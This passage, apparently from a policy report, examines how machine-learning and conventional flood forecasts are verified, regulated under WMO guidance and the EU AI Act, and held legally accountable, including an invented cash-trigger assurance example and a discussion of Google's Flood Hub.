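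Conventional flood services have often neglected this testing as well. In 1996 the US National Research Council advised the National Weather Service to start verifying its river forecasts systematically, and reviewers were still making similar recommendations in 2005 and 2006. It would be unfair to hold only learned models to this standard, so it is best to test both learned and conventional models.

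### What is advice and what is required

Almost all the international guidance on testing flood models is advice that services are free to ignore. This includes WMO's verification guidelines, which took dozens of experts seven years to write. According to WMO's *Milestones*, the agency is preparing a second edition of its manual on flood forecasting, now titled a guide, and has separate guidelines for assessing what a country's warning system needs. *Enhancing Forecast Verification in National Meteorological and Hydrological Services* (Pagano, 2025) offers a framework for building the forecast-checking skills that many services lack.

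WMO may eventually set entry requirements for global flood forecasts. Its Integrated Processing and Prediction System (WIPPS), through which forecasting centres supply products to national services, does not yet include global river-flood forecasts. Some of the newest of these forecasts come from companies and universities. WMO's *Global Flood Pilot* states that there is "currently no real standardized evaluation and verification process" for these products.

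WMO's Executive Council therefore ordered a pilot study. Its experts are to collect national services' views on how useful the forecasts are, and to suggest common formats and verification methods, as well as requirements for forecasts to enter WIPPS. WMO planned to present the results to its infrastructure commission in 2026. Any requirements would presumably apply only to forecasts in WIPPS, so a company could still publish untested forecasts on its own website. WMO calls rigorous verification essential before AI products are used operationally, but its experts are still developing ways to compare AI models with conventional ones.

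Standards for AI in disaster management are at an earlier stage. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, leads a Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions. The initiative was still working towards international standards in April, according to WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026). *Innovative Approaches to Natural Disaster Management* (2024), published by an ITU working group, gives preliminary guidance on collecting and managing data for such systems.

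ITU (2026) covers AI systems that communicate with the public in disasters, such as chatbots. It is labelled as informative, with no mandatory provisions. Even ITU's formal standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. The proposals from the WSIS Forum's *Session 366* (2026), part of a UN conference on information technology, are even more general. They include combining AI with physics-based river models and developing rules for transparency and accountability.

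A flood agency that buys forecasts, or a donor that pays for a cash programme, can make recommended tests a condition of the contract. This may be the quickest way to make the tests mandatory, because it needs no international agreement.

### An assurance argument for a five-day cash trigger

Developers and users can write a one-page case for relying on a forecast, stating the claim, the evidence for it and the findings that would invalidate it. The following example is invented.

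An aid agency works in 60 places on gauged rivers. When the flow forecast for five days ahead exceeds a set level at one of them, the agency pays 1,000 households there $100 each. If a five-year flood occurs without a trigger, the agency pays the same amount once the gauge records the flood. The agency claims that a five-year flood will follow at least half of the triggers, within two days of the forecast date, and that the trigger will catch at least 40% of such floods.

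The agency needs these numbers to budget for the 12 five-year floods it should expect each year across the 60 places. If the claim only just holds, it will pay early for 4.8 of them, pay late for 7.2 and pay 4.8 times where no flood comes. These payments total $1.68 million a year, including $480,000 to places that did not flood. If only a quarter of the triggers are right, the total rises to $2.64 million, and the fund may be empty when the next flood arrives.

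| What the agency must show | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is right often enough | Ten years of five-day reforecasts, with the trigger level chosen on five years and scored on the other five | The result holds only for one choice of years |
| No existing forecast would do as well | Scores for GloFAS and the national service on the same floods | Either one matches the model |
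| A five-year flow floods homes in these places | Residents' and officials' records of past floods | Embankments keep the water out |
| The money arrives in time | A full drill, from trigger to phone payment | Payments take more than five days |
| The live model is the one that the agency tested | A log of versions and a promise of notice from the developer | The developer changes the model or its weather data in mid-season |
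| Households still get help after a miss | A working gauge and a local observer at each place | The flood destroys the gauge and nobody reports it |

The first row needs a large safety margin. Five test years in 60 places would contain about 60 five-year floods. If the trigger goes off 48 times and catches 24 of these floods, half of the triggers are right, but the true share could be between about 36% and 64%. To be fairly confident that the true share is at least half, the agency would need about 31 correct triggers out of 48. The real uncertainty is larger, because one storm can set off several triggers.

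The agency should also decide in advance when to stop using the forecast trigger. It will have about ten triggers in an average year. If a flood follows two or fewer of the first ten, the agency should suspend the forecast trigger, pay on gauge readings alone and look for the cause of the false alarms.

For Google's version 2, the published results do not provide the evidence for the first row, because Cohen and colleagues did not count floods. The agency could count them itself from the public reforecasts and its 60 flow records, if those reforecasts come from the model now in service. It would have to collect the evidence on payments and flooded homes locally, whichever model it used.

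## Who answers for a wrong warning

An aid agency that pays out on a wrong forecast has to explain the mistake to its donors. It is harder to tell who should explain a wrong public flood warning, because a company may have built the model, a national service may have issued the warning, and a city may have decided whom to evacuate.

### Why one authority usually issues the warning

Most governments make one public body responsible for flood warnings, or divide the job between a national body and local ones. In India, the Central Water Commission forecasts river floods. In Nigeria, the Hydrological Services Agency (NIHSA) runs the river gauges and issues flood forecasts, according to Tukur's *Nigeria Hydrological Services Agency's Efforts Towards Flood Forcasting in Nigeria*. When Flood Hub became available in New Zealand, the country's emergency agency declined to comment on its merits and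 pointed the public to the official warnings, the NZ Herald reported.

A single authority spares people from choosing between contradictory warnings, which may take hours when one source tells a town to leave and another shows no flood. Official bodies also have information that outsiders lack. When reports spread that water from Cameroon's Lagdo Dam was flooding the Benue basin, NIHSA replied that the reservoir stood at 209.82 metres, more than six metres below its maximum, and was storing water, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *FG denies Lagdo Dam release as heavy rains fuel flooding*. A model without reservoir data could not have settled whether the reports were true.

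People can also hold a public authority to account through its minister, which they cannot do with Google. In February 2019, an Indian member of parliament asked the water minister what had come of the Commission's agreement with Google and whether the Commission had accurately predicted the floods in Kerala (Ministry of Water Resources, *Flood Management*, 2019).

Under WMO's guidelines for commercial weather companies, reprinted by Tudor Rose, companies should not publicly issue warnings or forecasts that bear on the safety of life in a country unless that country authorises them, and what they publish should be consistent with the official warnings. Because the guidelines cover forecasts too, a company can't avoid them by calling its alerts forecasts. But they are only advice, and WMO has since moved towards encouraging partnerships with companies. WMO's *Revised Guidelines for PPE* (public-private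 engagement) proposes an annex of national laws, since those laws decide what a company may publish.

Relying on one authority for public flood forecasts is risky if its system fails. In June 2026 the Central Water Commission's flood forecast website was inaccessible for over a week at the start of the monsoon, while flash floods hit the north-east, according to Counterview's *Flood alerts go missing as CWC website crashes at start of monsoon* (2026).

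### When a company's map and the national service disagree

In some countries Google only passes on official warnings, so its map cannot contradict them. Google's *Flood alerts now available for India* (2016) describes how it began this way in India, and GeoConnexion's *England one of first nations in Europe to get Google flood alerts* describes its later agreement to carry the Environment Agency's warnings in England. Google later started making its own forecasts in India, first in the Patna region, and the government supplied the river levels.

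According to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*, when Google works with a government, the flood agency supplies the warning levels and Google coordinates its alerts with the official ones. The FAQs contain no such commitment for Google's global forecasts, which cover many more countries and usually use warning levels based on past floods.

Two sources can forecast the same river flow but disagree about whether to warn. Suppose a town's embankment holds up to 1,200 cubic metres per second. The national service warns only above that flow, while a company warns above 800. If both forecast 900, the company's map shows a flood and the official site shows nothing. Residents can't tell whether the forecasts differ or only the warning levels unless both sources publish their warning levels.

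Public accounts of Flood Hub contradicting a national service during a flood are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that they agree, because the two often forecast different things. *From early warnings to anticipatory action* (Pelumi and Ogunwumi, 2026) reports that NIHSA identified over 14,000 Nigerian communities as high-risk in 2026. That is a seasonal outlook, while Flood Hub forecasts particular rivers on particular days. A village could be on NIHSA's list all season and show no flood on Flood Hub on most days without either being wrong.

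It can also be unclear whose forecast people acted on. GiveDirectly says it used Google's forecasts for its early payments in Kogi and that NIHSA advised on where to work. Pelumi and Ogunwumi appear to describe the same programme but attribute the forecasts to NIHSA. If the payments had gone to the wrong villages, residents might have blamed an agency that had not made the forecast.

#### What the disclaimers cover

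Flood Hub displays a notice that flood conditions are approximate and "for informational purposes only", with an instruction to check official sources. An older version advised against using Flood Hub as the only source of data in an emergency. Checking official sources is sensible where a working one exists, but it would not have helped anyone using the Commission's website during the outage, and it doesn't help on a river that no national service forecasts.

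The notices are also not well suited to Flood Hub's audience. Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub* reports that Google describes the tool as designed for governments, aid organisations and individuals at risk. Anyone can open its expert layer, but the article says Google intends the forecast points there, called virtual gauges, for experts and hydrologists.

Google gives a more specific caution to organisations that take the forecasts through its data feed. Its *REST Resource* describes a field that marks whether a location's model has passed a quality check, and advises care where it has not. The field is also marked true where there is no model, so a programmer has to read a second field as well. If an aid agency's software ignores these fields, its staff will not be able to tell checked forecasts from unchecked ones.

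### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by a closed list of uses. Two of these uses matter for floods: safety components in water supply, and tools that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the list, and the Commission's web pages *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* give examples. The table applies these examples to flood tools. The Commission's dispatch example concerns wildfires, and the table's last row is an inference from its examples for electricity grids.

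| Tool | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public flood forecast | Not high-risk | General forecasting with no link to dispatch |
| Flood-risk data that helps a commander position crews in advance | On the list, but exempt | Preparatory work that people evaluate and confirm |
| Tool that sends crews, or recommends where to send them | High-risk | Decisive role in dispatch |
| Prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk | Safety component of the water supply |
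| Inflow forecast that advises operators of a drinking-water dam | Probably not high-risk | Only informs people who have other safeguards |

Flood Hub's forecasts fall outside the high-risk rules, and Dublin's new alerts would too if they only forecast floods. If Dublin's system also recommended which streets the fire brigade should go to first, it would be high-risk, even if an officer made the final decision. A provider (the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market) can claim an exemption only by showing that the system's task is minor or preparatory.

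The water category covers only drinking water and waste water, so a dam or levee that only controls floods is outside it. It applies only to operators that a government has formally designated as critical. The Commission's draft also excludes tools that only inform, yet it classifies a prediction of sewer overflow as high-risk and a warning of a power cut as not high-risk, without explaining why. The distinction may depend on whether a backup is available. If so, an inflow forecast at a dam with no other safeguard could be high-risk.

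A later change in the law makes that more plausible. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July, two months after the Commission's draft. It defines a component as having a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This is broader than the draft's test, which requires direct protection of the infrastructure itself.

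#### The duties and their dates

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable training and test data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. That accuracy must be appropriate, but the Act gives no figure, so it sets no limit on how many false alarms a flood tool may produce. Users would still have to weigh the declared accuracy against the consequences of their own decisions.

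The amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including water supply and emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, systems already in use by the first date are exempt unless they change significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. Public bodies run most flood services, so the exemption would give most of these services less than three extra years.

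An organisation that turns an ordinary forecast into a high-risk tool becomes the tool's provider. The original developer must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer can avoid these duties by stating clearly that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate rule on written agreements between suppliers and providers exempts those who publish tools under a free and open-source licence. A city that built a dispatch tool from Google's released code would take on the provider's duties, and probably could not use that rule to demand Google's help.

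The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may matter more to someone whose house floods. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for injury or property damage from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. However, the directive's preamble excludes pure information, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A court would have to decide whether a flood forecast is more like software or information.

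### Failed warnings in court

People who sue over flood warnings face high barriers. In the United States, the Flood Control Act of 1928 protects the federal government from liability for flood damage. After the 1951 flood in Kansas City, businesses sued, alleging that federal employees had wrongly told them the river would not overflow. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *National Manufacturing Co. v. United States* (1954).

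Private forecasters have had protection too. In *Brandt v. The Weather Channel* (1999), a federal court in Florida dismissed a suit over the death of a man who had gone fishing after watching the channel's forecast, holding that the broadcaster owed its viewers no duty of care for its forecasts. A company that publishes free flood forecasts would presumably make the same argument, though a phone notification sent to people in the flood's path is more personal than a broadcast.

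In England, the Water Resources Act 1991 allowed the flood authority to run warning systems but did not require it to, which makes it hard to claim damages for a warning that never came. In India, section 74 of the Disaster Management Act 2005 protects officials from legal action over disaster warnings they give in their official capacity. Under section 54, anyone who circulates a false warning that leads to panic can go to prison for up to a year. Section 54 does not mention computer models, but a company that publishes its own warnings lacks the protection officials have.

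Proving that a better warning would have saved someone is also difficult. After the July 2021 floods in Germany's Ahr valley, prosecutors investigated the former head of the district over late warnings and evacuations. They closed the case in 2024 because they could not prove that acting earlier would have prevented the deaths. None of these cases involved a machine-learning forecast, which would raise the further question of whether the developer, the service or the weather centre caused the error.

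### Proof before publication, or control by national services

Courts judge a warning after the harm is done, while hydrologists are debating who should find the errors beforehand. Li and colleagues put much of that burden on developers, whom they hold responsible for publicity as well as modelling. They argue that choices made while building and testing a model affect how responsibility is divided between developers and users. On this view, a company that publishes forecasts in a poor country must provide the same proof as a national service.

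Nearing and Cohen want national services to run the models themselves, and describe Google's open-source framework as relatively easy and inexpensive to train. Hwirin Kim, who heads WMO's hydrological modelling and forecasting section, welcomed the release and supports tools led by WMO's member countries. A service that runs its own model can set its own warning levels and add what it knows about dams.

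Both positions have problems in a country with few gauges. Suppose only 12 of its 400 rivers have gauges. If a company had to prove its forecasts on each river before publishing them, it could not publish any for the other 388, and people there might have no forecast. "The same proof as a national service" could also be a weak standard, since many national services do not check their own forecasts systematically.

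Giving the service the code doesn't solve the problem either. Over the eight years of reforecasts, its 12 gauges would have recorded about 19 five-year floods. If the model caught 8 of them, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. The three hydrologists couldn't tell from this whether the model was poor or fairly good, and they would have no direct evidence about the ungauged rivers. They would also lack the local conventional models that the Czech institute used for comparison when it tested Google's model. Yet if the hydrologists issued the warnings, the public would blame them for the model's mistakes.

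A fairer division would make each party responsible for the errors it is able to find. The developer can test once, for every country, how the model responds to record rain or a missing weather feed, and can measure its accuracy on similar rivers elsewhere. The national service can find out whether a reservoir is full or an embankment will hold. For this to work, the developer has to tell the service what its tests found. The EU's rule on sharing known limitations and failure modes is a useful template, and a donor or government could write it into an agreement even where the Act does not apply.

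Li and colleagues' view is strongest where no official stands between the developer and the public. Google's global programme sends flood notifications straight to people's phones without needing approval from a national service. Google says on its help page that these notifications must meet a higher confidence threshold than the forecasts on its map, but it doesn't say there what the threshold is or how often the notifications have been wrong. Only Google is in a position to check a notification before a family leaves home because of it.
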